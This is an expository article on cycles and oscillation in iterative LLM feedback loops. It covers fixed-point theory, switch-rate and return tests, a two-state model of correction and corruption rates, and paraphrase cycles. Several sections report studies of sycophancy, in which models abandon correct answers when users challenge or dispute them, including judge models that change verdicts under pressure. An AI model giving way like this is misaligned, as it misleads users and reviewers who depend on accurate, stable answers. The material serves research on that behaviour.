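# Cycles and oscillation in iterative AI feedback loops

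## Fixed points, cycles and how to tell a cycle from chance

In an iterative AI feedback loop, a model's output becomes the input for another round of work by the same model or a different one. Most such loops use a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model may criticise and rewrite its own draft, repair its own code, or revise its own instructions. Several models may debate a question or play a game in which each reacts to the others' earlier moves. Designers usually expect later rounds to improve on earlier ones, or at least to settle down. Some loops behave this way, but in others the model returns to an answer it had abandoned, or removes a change and then makes it again. Repeated return like this is called oscillation, whether or not it is exactly periodic.

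Several other behaviours can be mistaken for oscillation. A loop drifts when its output keeps changing without returning to anything earlier. Agents deadlock when they keep disagreeing and none of them changes its answer. A loop can also settle on a wrong answer, and when outputs are partly random, an earlier answer can reappear by chance. To distinguish these behaviours, researchers have borrowed terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of applying the same rule repeatedly. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) reviews work of this sort, in which traits such as toxicity and difficulty moved towards equilibrium values as texts were repeatedly rewritten, while repeatedly rewritten code sometimes alternated between a few variants, depending on the prompt.

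### States and update rules

Suppose a job applicant pastes a cover letter into a chatbot with the request "Improve this letter", then pastes the result into a fresh chat with the same request, and keeps repeating this. The state of a loop is everything that its next step depends on. Here the state is only the current letter, because every chat starts empty and the request never changes. The update rule F turns one state into the next, in this case through one call to the model. If x(t) is the letter after t rounds, then x(t+1) = F(x(t)). *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) writes such loops in the same form and builds F from two parts, a prompt template that wraps the current text and the model call that follows.

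If the chatbot returns the letter unchanged, the letter is a fixed point. If it cuts the paragraph on volunteering to make the letter shorter, restores it in the next round to make the letter warmer, and then cuts it again, the loop has entered a cycle of period two, alternating between two versions. A cycle of period k repeats a sequence of k distinct states. Real loops often reach a region where further rounds make only very small changes, which is called an approximate fixed point.

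### Why a deterministic loop must repeat itself

Suppose the letter has four versions: A is the applicant's original, B is a short version, C is a longer version with a personal story, and D is a formal version. A deterministic rule, which always gives the same result for the same input, sends A to B, B to C, C to B, and D to D. Starting from A, the loop runs A, B, C, B, C and so on forever. Starting from D, it stays at D. A is a transient state, meaning that the loop passes through it once and never returns.

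Every run ends in a fixed point or a cycle, wherever the arrows point. With four possible states, the first five entries of any run must contain some state twice. From the second appearance on, the rule receives the same input as before, so it produces the same successors in the same order. The run then repeats this loop, which is a fixed point if its length is one and a cycle otherwise. The same reasoning holds for any finite number of states N, with a repeat guaranteed within the first N + 1 entries.

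Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) used this argument as an experimental method in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*. They had a model look for bugs in a program, gave it only the current version of the code each time, and used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They stopped a run as soon as a program recurred, because the run would repeat from there. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed a length in a C++ program from l − k + 1 to l − k and changed it back in the next round, both times reporting that the existing line was a miscalculation.

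The guarantee that a loop will eventually repeat is little use for predicting when it will. Even if a text is limited to 12,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are about 10^24,000 possible texts, so a loop could keep producing new ones for longer than anyone will run it. When LLM loops repeat within a few rounds, it is because the model strongly favours certain outputs.

A stronger property rules out cycles altogether. An update rule is a contraction if there is a number q below one such that applying the rule to any two states leaves them at most q times as far apart as before. With q = 1/2, the distance between two letters at least halves each round, so after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the original distance remains. In a space without missing limit points, the Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point, which the loop approaches from every start.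 A contraction cannot swap two distinct states A and B, because the swap would leave the distance between them unchanged when it should shrink. The four-letter example fails the condition for this reason.

Tacheny notes that classical stability theorems need bounds on how much the rule can stretch distances, and that these bounds cannot be verified for text transformations driven by a prompt. When researchers call an LLM loop contractive, they generally mean that they saw it settle.

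A loop also cannot cycle if some quantity falls at every step that changes the state, because returning to an earlier state would require that quantity to rise. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gives an example from a loop that feeds back numbers instead of words. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It represents each token internally as a list of numbers called an embedding. Jones kept the prompt fixed and fed back the average of the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If the network is removed, leaving only the conversion from embeddings to probabilities and back, the loop lowers an energy at every step and so cannot cycle, but this guarantee does not hold for the loop with the network.

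The counting argument doesn't apply to Jones's loop either, because the loop's states vary continuously. Brouwer's theorem, another result about continuous maps, still guarantees that a fixed point exists, but the loop need not reach it. The loop's behavior depended on the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and on the strength of a fixed vector that Jones added to the network's internal state. Under some settings the loop fell into repeating text, and under others it was chaotic, meaning that it did not repeat and that tiny differences between two runs grew. For a model with half a billion parameters, 30% of the points tested in one closely studied region of settings met the criterion for chaos. When Jones ran a random sample of those for 100,000 steps, 74% stayed chaotic, so some of the apparent chaos was only a long transient.

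### Growing transcripts and random sampling

Most deployed loops differ from the cover-letter example in at least one of two ways. The first is that they keep a memory of earlier rounds. In an ordinary conversation, the transcript stays in the prompt and gets longer each round, so the state never recurs, even if the model answers yes, no, yes, no. The second "yes" follows a transcript that already contains a reversal, so the next answer may differ from the one that followed the first "yes". A cycle in the output is therefore evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the cycle will continue.

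Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, distinguishes the model, which generates text, from the rule that puts that text into the next state. A "replace" rule keeps only the latest output, as in the cover-letter loop. An "append" rule adds the output to the transcript. The same model can behave differently under the two rules, so stability is a property of the whole loop, not just the model. Kaplanski's append loops also drop the oldest text once the transcript exceeds 12,000 characters, as many working systems do in some form. This makes the number of states finite again. If two outputs alternate for long enough to fill the retained transcript, the state starts to recur too.

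The second departure is randomness. Models usually sample the next token from their probabilities, so the same state can lead to different successors. Wang-Lin and colleagues describe the update rule in this case as a Markov transition kernel, which gives a probability for each possible next state. If every text has at least a small probability of following every other, the loop eventually leaves every state and breaks every cycle, but the share of time it spends in each state is stable over a long run. Many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling, and in those systems closed loops can survive.

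The share of rounds in which a model gives each answer can hide how often it changes its answer. A model that switches between yes and no with probability 0.9 each round and one that switches with probability 0.1 both answer yes half the time over a long run. The first switches in nine rounds out of ten on average, while the second holds each answer for an average of ten rounds.

Sampling also makes separate runs diverge. Kaplanski had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini continue its own text and found that two runs with the same starting text and settings ended in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time. Deterministic settings do not always prevent this. Jones repeated runs after changing only how the computer grouped requests into a batch, which alters the rounding of numbers. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. Such small disturbances tend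 to die out once a loop has settled into a stable cycle.

### Testing for a return

The simplest test for a cycle of period two checks whether the latest answer equals the one two rounds back and differs from the one in between. Without the second condition, an answer that never changed would pass.

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, apply this test to the final answers of models that correct their own reasoning. They allowed at most three corrections per task, so at most four answers, and counted a task as oscillating if the pattern occurred at least once. On 440 reasoning tasks with GPT-4, simply asking the model to reconsider produced an oscillation rate of 14.5%. Three established correction methods had rates between 8.4% and 11.2%. The paper's own system, which diagnoses the type of error and can roll back a bad revision, had a rate of 3.6%.

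Whether 14.5% is high depends on the rate expected by chance. When a fair coin is tossed four times, six of the 16 equally likely sequences of heads (H) and tails (T) contain a return: HTHH, HTHT, THTH, THTT, HHTH and TTHT. By this definition, a coin "oscillates" in 37.5% of runs, more than twice the highest rate that Wu and colleagues measured, even though each toss is independent of the others.

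Few models split their answers evenly on most questions, so a biased coin makes a fairer comparison. If one answer comes up with probability p in every round, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one return in four rounds is 2p(1−p) − 2p²(1−p)². For p = 0.9 this is about 16%. A model that gave its usual answer about 91% of the time and a single rival answer otherwise would have a return rate of 14.5% without any cycling. The measured rate does not prove that the returns were due to chance, because a minority of tasks with strict alternation and a majority with none could produce the same average. Early stopping also complicates the comparison, because a run that ends after one correction cannot show a return, and the *CyberCorrect* system stops as soon as its error score levels off.

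Accidental returns also become more likely as the number of rounds grows. Ten tosses of a fair coin show at least one return with probability 83%, so a single return in a long run is almost no evidence of a cycle. The probability that all ten tosses alternate is only 1 in 512. Accidental returns are rarer for open-ended questions, which have many possible answers. With ten equally likely answers, the chance of a return in four rounds falls to about 17%.

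Whole texts have no ready-made chance baseline like that of a coin toss, so experimenters have to construct one. Kaplanski compares the amount of recurrence in a loop with the amount in the same outputs after shuffling and, where possible, in outputs produced without feedback. Shuffling preserves how often each kind of text occurs but destroys the order, so a pattern that remains after shuffling does not depend on order. Recurrence, or time spent near one kind of text, counts only if it exceeds the baseline by at least two standard deviations.

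### The switch rate

A return test looks for a particular pattern. The switch rate S, the share of adjacent rounds in which the choice changes, uses every transition. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, relate it to chance for the case of two options:

S = 2p(1−p)(1−r)

Here p is the share of rounds in which the agent picks the first option, and r is the correlation between its choices in adjacent rounds. The correlation is positive if choices tend to persist, negative if they tend to reverse, and zero if each is independent of the one before.

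The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which implies that the agent picks the first option twice in a row with probability p² + rp(1−p). Subtracting this from p gives the probability of a change from the first option to the second, p(1−p)(1−r). Changes in the other direction are equally frequent in the long run, so S = 2p(1−p)(1−r).

The product p(1−p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals one quarter, so 2p(1−p) never exceeds one half. A memoryless agent has r = 0, so its expected switch rate cannot exceed one half either. If S is above one half, then r must be negative whatever the value of p, and the agent is reversing itself more often than independent choice allows. Lorè and colleagues found a switch rate of 94.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B playing repeated games without messages, which is far above what a memoryless agent could sustain.

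A switching rate above one half implies a negative correlation between successive choices, but a lower rate does not rule one out. For example, an agent that picks one of two options 90% of the time and switches in 20% of rounds has a slightly negative correlation, because memoryless choice would give a switching rate of 18%. Interpreting a rate below one half therefore requires knowing p, the probability of picking a given option.

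The bound also assumes that there are two options, that the rate is measured over a long run, and that p stays the same from round to round. With ten equally likely answers, memoryless choice switches 90% of the time. With only nine transitions, a fair coin has a 50% chance of switching in five or more of them. An agent that draws independently, but with p at 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.1 in even ones, switches 82% of the time because its policy alternates, which is a different kind of cycle. A high rate over a short run also does not show that the pattern will last. Lorè and colleagues point out that the nine transitions in their ten-round games are too few to distinguish a settled cycle from a transient that has yet to converge.

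### Strings, meanings and answers

All of these tests require deciding when two outputs count as the same. Tacheny judged this by meaning. He converted each text into an embedding (here one list of numbers for the whole text), measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale adjusted to human judgements, and sorted loops into three regimes. A contractive loop eventually stays within one cluster of similar texts. An oscillatory loop keeps revisiting a finite set of clusters. An exploratory loop moves about without any stable cluster, which corresponds roughly to drift.

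He then ran two loops for 50 rounds each with DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open model, sampling at temperature 0.8. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In the first loop, the model was told to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning. Adjacent versions stayed very similar, between 0.82 and 0.95 on the adjusted scale, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. Tacheny classed this loop as contractive. In the second, the model was told to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Similarity between adjacent versions mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and no cluster formed under any of three settings. He classed this loop as exploratory. He never observed the oscillatory regime.

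That absence is partly due to the measuring method. A cluster had to consist of consecutive texts with a similarity of at least 0.8, apart from lapses of no more than two rounds at a time. A loop that alternated strictly between two dissimilar texts would break this condition at every step, form no cluster, and count as exploratory. The sentences from the negation loop, which Tacheny prints in full, come close to this case. From round 20 to round 50, every even-numbered sentence presents reality as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one as fixed, objective or ordered. Because no wording recurs, only drift is visible when the strings are compared, but comparing the stances reveals 30 reversals in a row, as one would expect from an instruction to negate.

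The contractive loop also alternates, on a small scale. From round 3 to round 13, its description of music switches every round between variants of "bridges cultural divides" and "transcends cultural boundaries", while the meaning stays the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, compared paraphrases character by character and reported cycles of period two in loops that largely preserved the meaning. Kaplanski, using GPT-4o-mini and much larger samples, also labels paraphrasing an oscillatory two-cycle. He labels summarise-and-negate loops absorbing because their outputs collapse into one rhetorical template. Both labels differ from Tacheny's. The models and exact prompts also differed, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole disagreement.

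Wu and colleagues use a third standard, which compares only final answers. Two solutions count as the same if they reach the same result, even if their reasoning has nothing in common. This suits a user who cares only about the result, but it discards part of the state. Even under a deterministic rule, the same answer can lead to different successors if the reasoning behind it has changed, so a return to an old answer does not imply that the process has entered a cycle. In program repair, a program's text can change in every round of a cycle while its test verdict stays the same. Some of the cycles that Wang-Lin and colleagues recorded consist entirely of programs that pass every test, while in others the program alternates between passing and failing.

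## Answers that change when a model is challenged

Oscillation is easiest to recognise when a question has only a few possible answers, because it is clear whether two answers match. In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), a simulated user asked a model a yes/no or multiple-choice question and then challenged its answer, for example with "Are you sure?" A flip meant that the model's final answer differed from its first.

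In 67,640 conversations, covering ten models, seven tasks and five wordings of the challenge, models changed an average of 46% of their answers when challenged. The rate ranged from 10% for Google's PaLM-bison to 69% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Every model lost accuracy, with an average drop of 17 percentage points. The drop also varied with the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell by 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

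These models are long out of date. Each conversation contained only one challenge, so the study could not show whether a model would return to its first answer if challenged again. It also had no control in which the user asked for the answer again without challenging it, so some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the challenge.

### Later experiments

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested argument instead of social pressure. They instructed a model to write one to ten sentences in favour of a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session they asked the model the question normally and, if it answered correctly, showed it the argument and asked again. Across 57 subjects, the seven models tested abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument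 itself in an earlier session raised the rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points. This could be a problem for loops in which a model reads its own criticism. The experiment measured only a single change of answer, from right to wrong.

Huang and Zhang (2026) added the missing control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of its own judgement or of accuracy. They replayed a short transcript (a question, an answer, one challenging line and a request to answer again) and compared it with the same transcript without the challenge. The effect of the challenge is the difference between the two flip rates. They ran about 760,000 such replays on eleven recent models, again with at most one flip per replay.

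One study used 240 short moral scenarios to compare how models respond to users who state the opposite opinion and to users who dispute the answer without proposing another. The models' rankings under the two kinds of challenge were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, while a mild dispute raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Neither challenge changed Claude Opus 5's flip rate.

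A model that always gives way on a yes/no question can either settle on one answer or oscillate, depending on the user, whose challenges are part of the update rule. If the user holds the same opposing opinion in every round, the model adopts it and stays there, which is a fixed point. If the user disputes whatever the model has just answered, the model alternates between yes and no for as long as the user continues.

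*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges over ten turns of pressure. Their tasks included labelling texts as safe or unsafe, or as written by a human or an AI. Under repeated mild doubt, the share of two-option verdicts that differed from the original rose from 14.0% after one turn to 26.7% after ten. When the user claimed that independent reviewers all disagreed, it rose from 32.3% to 43.5%. When another model wrote each challenge in response to the conversation so far, it rose from 30.5% to 54.5%. Changes that carried no new information, such as asking again or adding random characters to the prompt, altered only 2–9% of verdicts. The researchers chose difficult items, and the rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 percentage points lower on an unfiltered sample from one dataset.

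The study recorded a verdict at every turn, so its data could show whether a judge returned to its original verdict. But its headline measure compares only the original verdict with the one after ten turns, so a judge that flipped and came back counts as unmoved. The scripts also make a return less likely, because any verdict a challenge names is the opposite of the original, even after the judge has adopted it. Two-option verdicts mostly flipped on the first turn or never, much as the argument about a fixed opposing opinion would suggest. *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's latest reply, which leaves more room for repeated reversals.

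### The two-state model

A simple model shows what would happen if the challenges continued. It sorts answers into right and wrong and uses two rates. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that become right in one round, and the corruption rate e is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a is the current accuracy, a share 1−e of the right answers survives and a share c of the wrong ones joins them, so the next accuracy is

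a′ = a(1−e) + (1−a)c

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) both use this model, with different names for the rates.

Accuracy stops changing when a′ = a. The equation then reduces to ae = (1−a)c, which means that corruptions and corrections are equally numerous, and its solution is the resting point a* = c/(c+e). To see how accuracy gets there, rewrite the rule as a′ = c + (1−c−e)a. The resting point satisfies the same equation, a* = c + (1−c−e)a*, and subtracting one from the other gives

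a′ − a* = (1−c−e)(a − a*)

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between accuracy and its resting point by 1−c−e. If c+e is below one, accuracy approaches the resting point from one side. If c+e is above one, the multiplier is negative and accuracy jumps to the other side of the resting point each round.

If c = 0.8 and e = 0.6, the resting point is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.571, and the multiplier is −0.4. Starting at 0.9, accuracy falls to 0.44, rises to 0.624, falls to 0.550 and rises to 0.580. Each swing is 60% smaller than the last, so a graph of accuracy would look flat after a few more rounds.

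Individual answers keep changing even after the average accuracy settles. At the resting point, a share a*e of all answers turns from right to wrong in each round, and an equal share turns from wrong to right. The total is 2ce/(c+e), which is about 69% here. With c = 0.08 and e = 0.06, the resting accuracy is the same, but only about 7% of answers flip per round. An experimenter who records only accuracy therefore can't tell whether few or most answers are still changing.

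The multiplier 1−c−e is also the correlation between correctness in adjacent rounds, so the switch-rate formula given earlier yields the same 2ce/(c+e). Average accuracy alternates when this correlation is negative. This happens when c exceeds 1−e, meaning the model is more likely to answer correctly in the next round if its present answer is wrong than if it is right. A challenge to the present answer can cause this, though it would be surprising in a model that is simply answering again.

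The FlipFlop results come close to this threshold in one two-option task on legal texts. Averaged over models, challenges overturned 49.2% of right answers and 58.6% of wrong ones. With only two options, every flip from a wrong answer is a correction, so c+e is about 1.08. The accuracy of a model with exactly these rates would overshoot its resting point by only 8% of its original distance from that point, and the swing would be hard to see by the next round. Just over half of the model's answers would still flip in each round.

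### When another round helps

The change in accuracy over one round is (1−a)c − ae. This is positive only if

c/e > a/(1−a)

Liu and Meng propose this inequality as a rule for deciding whether to iterate. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives it independently and points out how quickly it becomes harder to satisfy as accuracy rises. At 75% accuracy, corrections must be three times as likely as corruptions for a round to break even. At 95% they must be 19 times as likely, and if e exceeds 1/19, about 5%, the round lowers accuracy whatever the correction rate.

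In the FlipFlop experiment, GPT-4's first answers were 88.4% accurate. Challenging it could therefore raise its accuracy only if the rate at which it corrected wrong answers (c) was more than about 7.6 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones (e). When challenged, it abandoned 10.4% of its right answers and changed 30.3% of its wrong ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, c/e would have been only 2.9. GPT-4 was among the steadiest models tested, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points.

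Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading another model's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. These rates are specific to the models, prompt and task, so a designer who changes any of these has to measure the rates again.

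The rule covers only the next round, and when c+e exceeds one, applying it after each round gives alternating results: continue, then stop. In the worked example, c/e is about 1.33. At an accuracy of 0.44, a/(1−a) is 0.79, which is below c/e, so another round helps. That round raises accuracy to 0.624, where a/(1−a) is 1.66, which is above c/e, so another round does harm. Stopping there leaves accuracy above the resting point but far below the starting accuracy of 0.9.

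### Correction without outside information

In many loops, the model reviews its own answer without a challenger and decides whether to change it, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. In 2024 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that one round of this lowered GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems from 191 to 183. Reitich shows that, because only nine answers were wrong at first, GPT-4 corrected at most nine and changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

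Huang's team also ran a version that checked each answer against the true one and left right answers alone. The score rose to 195, so exactly four answers were corrected. Outside information of this kind sets e to zero. Accuracy after t rounds is then 1 − (1−c)^t(1−a₀), where a₀ is the initial accuracy, and it climbs towards 100% for any positive c. The loop never leaves a right answer, so no cycle can pass through one. Yang and colleagues confirmed the predicted curve by stopping each run as soon as it produced a right answer.

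A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), reached a similar view. It found no earlier work showing that self-correction succeeds on general tasks with feedback from prompted models alone. Self-correction did succeed with reliable external feedback, after large-scale additional training, and on tasks with unusually favourable properties, such as answers that divide into separately checkable parts. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why self-correction fails without feedback on whether an answer is right.

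Work from 2026 attributes much of the problem to the decision to revise. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could not reliably recognise their own right answers, so over repeated rounds they introduced more errors than they corrected. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested 11 models on yes/no questions with five different instructions to reconsider, holding the initial answers fixed. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, with a neutral one lowering it least. More forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

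### How well the assumptions hold

The two-state model assumes that c and e stay constant between rounds, that only the current answer matters, and that all wrong answers are alike. Yang and colleagues tested it under favourable conditions, repeating each question to eight models for five rounds, on eight datasets, and showing the model only its latest answer each time. Measured rates for Llama 3 8B stayed nearly constant, and its final accuracy was the same whether the researchers set the starting accuracy to 0%, 100% or a value in between. The multiplier 1−c−e lay between zero and one, so accuracy approached its resting point without alternating.

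Constant flip rates fit less well when the loop keeps earlier answers in the prompt. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, ran six models for up to five rounds with all previous attempts visible. When the models wrote free-text answers, accuracy rose in the first round or two and then often levelled off or declined, as harmful flips became more common. With constant rates, accuracy can approach its resting point steadily or alternate around it, but it cannot rise and then keep falling. In multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the models rarely flipped in either direction.

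Rates also differ between questions. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's answer to every moral scenario 21 times before applying any pressure. When those answers were split, a challenge moved the model almost 40 points more than when all 21 agreed. Reitich found that a single pair of rates predicted accuracy on a mixed set of arithmetic problems with an average error of 0.8 points. For sets of uniform difficulty, the error grew to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level of difficulty roughly halved it.

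Averaging over questions can hide a cycle. For example, a model might always get 40 of 100 questions right and another 40 wrong, while its answers to the other 20 alternate between right and wrong every round, with ten right at any moment. In each round, ten of the 50 right answers become wrong and ten of the 50 wrong ones become right, so c and e are both 0.2. Accuracy stays at 50%, and because c+e is 0.4, the pooled model shows no sign of alternation. It predicts that 4% of answers will flip twice in a row, but 20% do. Detecting the difference requires tracking each question over at least three rounds.

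Reitich tested the assumption of no memory by chaining two operations. In the first, Mistral answered a problem and then answered again after reading a solution by Llama 3.2. In the second, Qwen 2.5 checked Mistral's second answer and replaced it if necessary. If the outcome of the second step depends only on whether the answer it receives is correct, multiplying the probabilities for the two steps should predict the outcome of the whole chain. The prediction was close on average, but for one group of problems a probability was off by 13 percentage points. Because the two steps were different operations, the test does not show whether a model that has already reversed itself is more likely to do so again.

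The two-state model's remaining simplification is that it groups all wrong answers together. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) separates wrong answers that stay the same from those that change to a different wrong answer. A loop that alternates between two wrong options on a multiple-choice question is a cycle of period two, but in the two-state model it stays in the "wrong" state throughout.

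### Recorded returns

There is less direct evidence that models return to abandoned answers than that they flip. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) tracked answers over a series of self-correction steps and gives an example in which a model switched from the correct option to an incorrect one and reverted at the next step. It also compares how many questions a model had answered correctly at least once with how many it answered correctly at a given step. The second number fell sharply over the steps, so models were abandoning correct answers they had found. However, being right at least once is easy, and a random baseline overtook one of the model's settings on that measure within five steps.

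Wu and colleagues counted returns across a whole benchmark. The rate was 14.5% when the model was simply asked to reconsider, which is about what a memoryless model with one strongly preferred answer could produce. The rate was 11.2% for Self-Refine, a method in which the model writes feedback on its draft and then revises it.

The other figures for the bare request allow a rough check against the two-state model. Accuracy rose from 58.4% without correction to 61.2% with it, and 32.4% of initially wrong answers ended up right, so about 18% of initially right answers ended up wrong. Constant rates of roughly c = 0.13 and e = 0.08 reproduce these totals over three rounds, but they would produce a return on only about 2% of tasks. The measured rate is seven times higher. The excess could come from a minority of unstable questions, swaps between different wrong answers, or a real tendency to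 reverse the last change. Totals for the whole benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Tests that removed parts of the paper's system suggest that diagnosing errors and deciding when to stop do more to suppress oscillation than being able to undo a bad revision. The oscillation rate rose from 3.6% to 12.1% without the component that diagnoses errors, and to 10.3% without the component that decides when to stop. It rose to 4.2% when only the ability to roll back a bad revision was removed.

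### Giving way and recomputing

A model may change its answer because it reworked the problem and found a mistake, or because it gave in to the user, and a flip rate does not distinguish the two. Huang and Zhang separated them using arithmetic questions with known answers. Each question described a small program that updates two counters, and the model had to say whether one counter had passed a threshold after a given number of rounds. The researchers counted a reply as recomputing if it included at least three intermediate values.

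When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly worked through the problem again. Its replies showed this recomputation 15% of the time without a challenge and 70–91% of the time under four of the six polite challenges, where 85–94% of the replies that showed it ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way. When the user stated an opposing opinion, 98% of its replies without visible work flipped, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. Sonnet's behaviour shows that a model can correct itself without outside information, at least on problems that it can work through again.

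In the two-state model, recomputing an answer and always yielding can both produce a high correction rate (c) on a two-option question, because a model that always yields also abandons every wrong answer. A test that starts only from wrong answers would therefore not tell the two behaviours apart. They differ in the corruption rate (e). If a model recomputes and gets nine in ten right, c = 0.9 and e = 0.1, so the multiplier is zero and accuracy reaches its resting point of 90% in one round. If a model yields to every dispute, c and e are both 1, so the multiplier is −1 and the swings in accuracy never shrink.

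Some returns to an earlier answer need neither explanation. Huang and Zhang also replayed transcripts in which the model had committed to an answer it gave in only a minority of samples. Under an opposing opinion, nine of ten models moved back towards their usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points more than in the control, almost regardless of the content of the challenge. If a challenge pushes a model off its usual answer, the next request may bring it back because that answer is more probable. The answers would then run A, B, A, even though the second challenge had not persuaded the model of anything.

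Written reasoning can make a model less likely to change its answer when challenged, whether or not the answer is right. In a smaller experiment on 21 arithmetic settings, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's answers with prepared text. When a correct answer came with its full derivation, challenges raised the flip rate by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the text gave just the final value and verdict. A derivation with an error planted in one step also made Sonnet less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer. When the user merely disputed the answer, the flawed derivation reduced the effect of the challenge by 29 points under one wording and 41 under another. Sonnet still rejected the flawed derivation in 57% and 38% of its replies to those challenges, respectively, compared with only 6% and 4% for the correct one. Tests on new problems did not clearly confirm the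 effect for correct derivations, so its strength may depend on the particular arithmetic.

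## Rewriting the same text again and again

A paragraph of prose has no single right version, so a model that rewrites one can always find something else to change. In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, the feedback-and-revision method mentioned earlier. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, give the method's reported gains as 5 to 40 percentage points across tasks. Early studies mostly measured whether the final text was better than the draft. More recent experiments drop the separate feedback step, give the model only the latest text and a fixed instruction, and record what happens over many rounds.

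### Fifteen rounds of paraphrasing

Wang and colleagues had eight models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds, with each round starting from the previous paraphrase. The human-written texts included 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. In each round, the model produced ten candidates at temperature 0.6, and the researchers kept the one the model gave the highest probability.

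They measured the difference between two versions by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If T₁ to T₁₅ are the successive paraphrases and d is this distance, the periodicity score is

τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T₁₅, T₁₃)] / 13

A loop that alternates exactly between two versions scores 1. On the English sentences, six of the models scored from 0.60 (Llama 3 70B) to 0.86 (Qwen 2.5 7B), with GPT-4o at 0.81 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.83. A score of 0.83 means versions two rounds apart differed by 0.17 on average.

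The alternation is usually inexact. In one sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote "safeguard to prevent" in round 7, "protection to stop" in round 8 and "safeguard to prevent" again in round 9. But in round 8 it also changed a "majority" of 51 senators to a "simple majority", and it kept that change in round 9.

### What the score leaves out

Unlike the return test described earlier, the periodicity score does not require adjacent versions to differ, so a text that never changes also scores 1. Slow drift scores highly too, because the edit distance between two versions cannot exceed the sum of the changes made between them. If each round changes about 3% of the characters, versions two rounds apart differ by at most about 6%, and the score is at least about 0.94 whether the changes reverse each other or accumulate.

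Identifying a cycle therefore also requires the distance between adjacent versions, which should be much larger than the distance between versions two rounds apart. If both distances are small, the text has settled or is changing slowly, and if both are large, the model keeps producing new wordings.

Wang and colleagues give this comparison for one test, in which a longer prompt told GPT-4o-mini to vary its vocabulary and sentence structure. Versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, so the model was returning part of the way to its earlier wording. They also plotted the distance between every pair of versions. For all the models, the plots alternate between light and dark, as they would if the odd and even rounds formed separate clusters.

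Their sample texts show the same thing. A paragraph praising Australia mentions "fair compensation", the "presence" of unions and "stunning" landscapes in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, but "fair pay", the "influence" of unions and "breathtaking" landscapes in rounds 2, 4 and 6. The original ends by calling Australia the best country in the world. By round 5 this has become "one of the most remarkable places in the world", and the stronger claim has not returned by round 7. A text can therefore alternate between synonyms while its meaning moves steadily away from the original.

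### Why paraphrases come in pairs

According to Wang and colleagues, the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, A is usually a good paraphrase of B. A model that strongly prefers certain wordings will therefore tend to return to A when asked to reword B.

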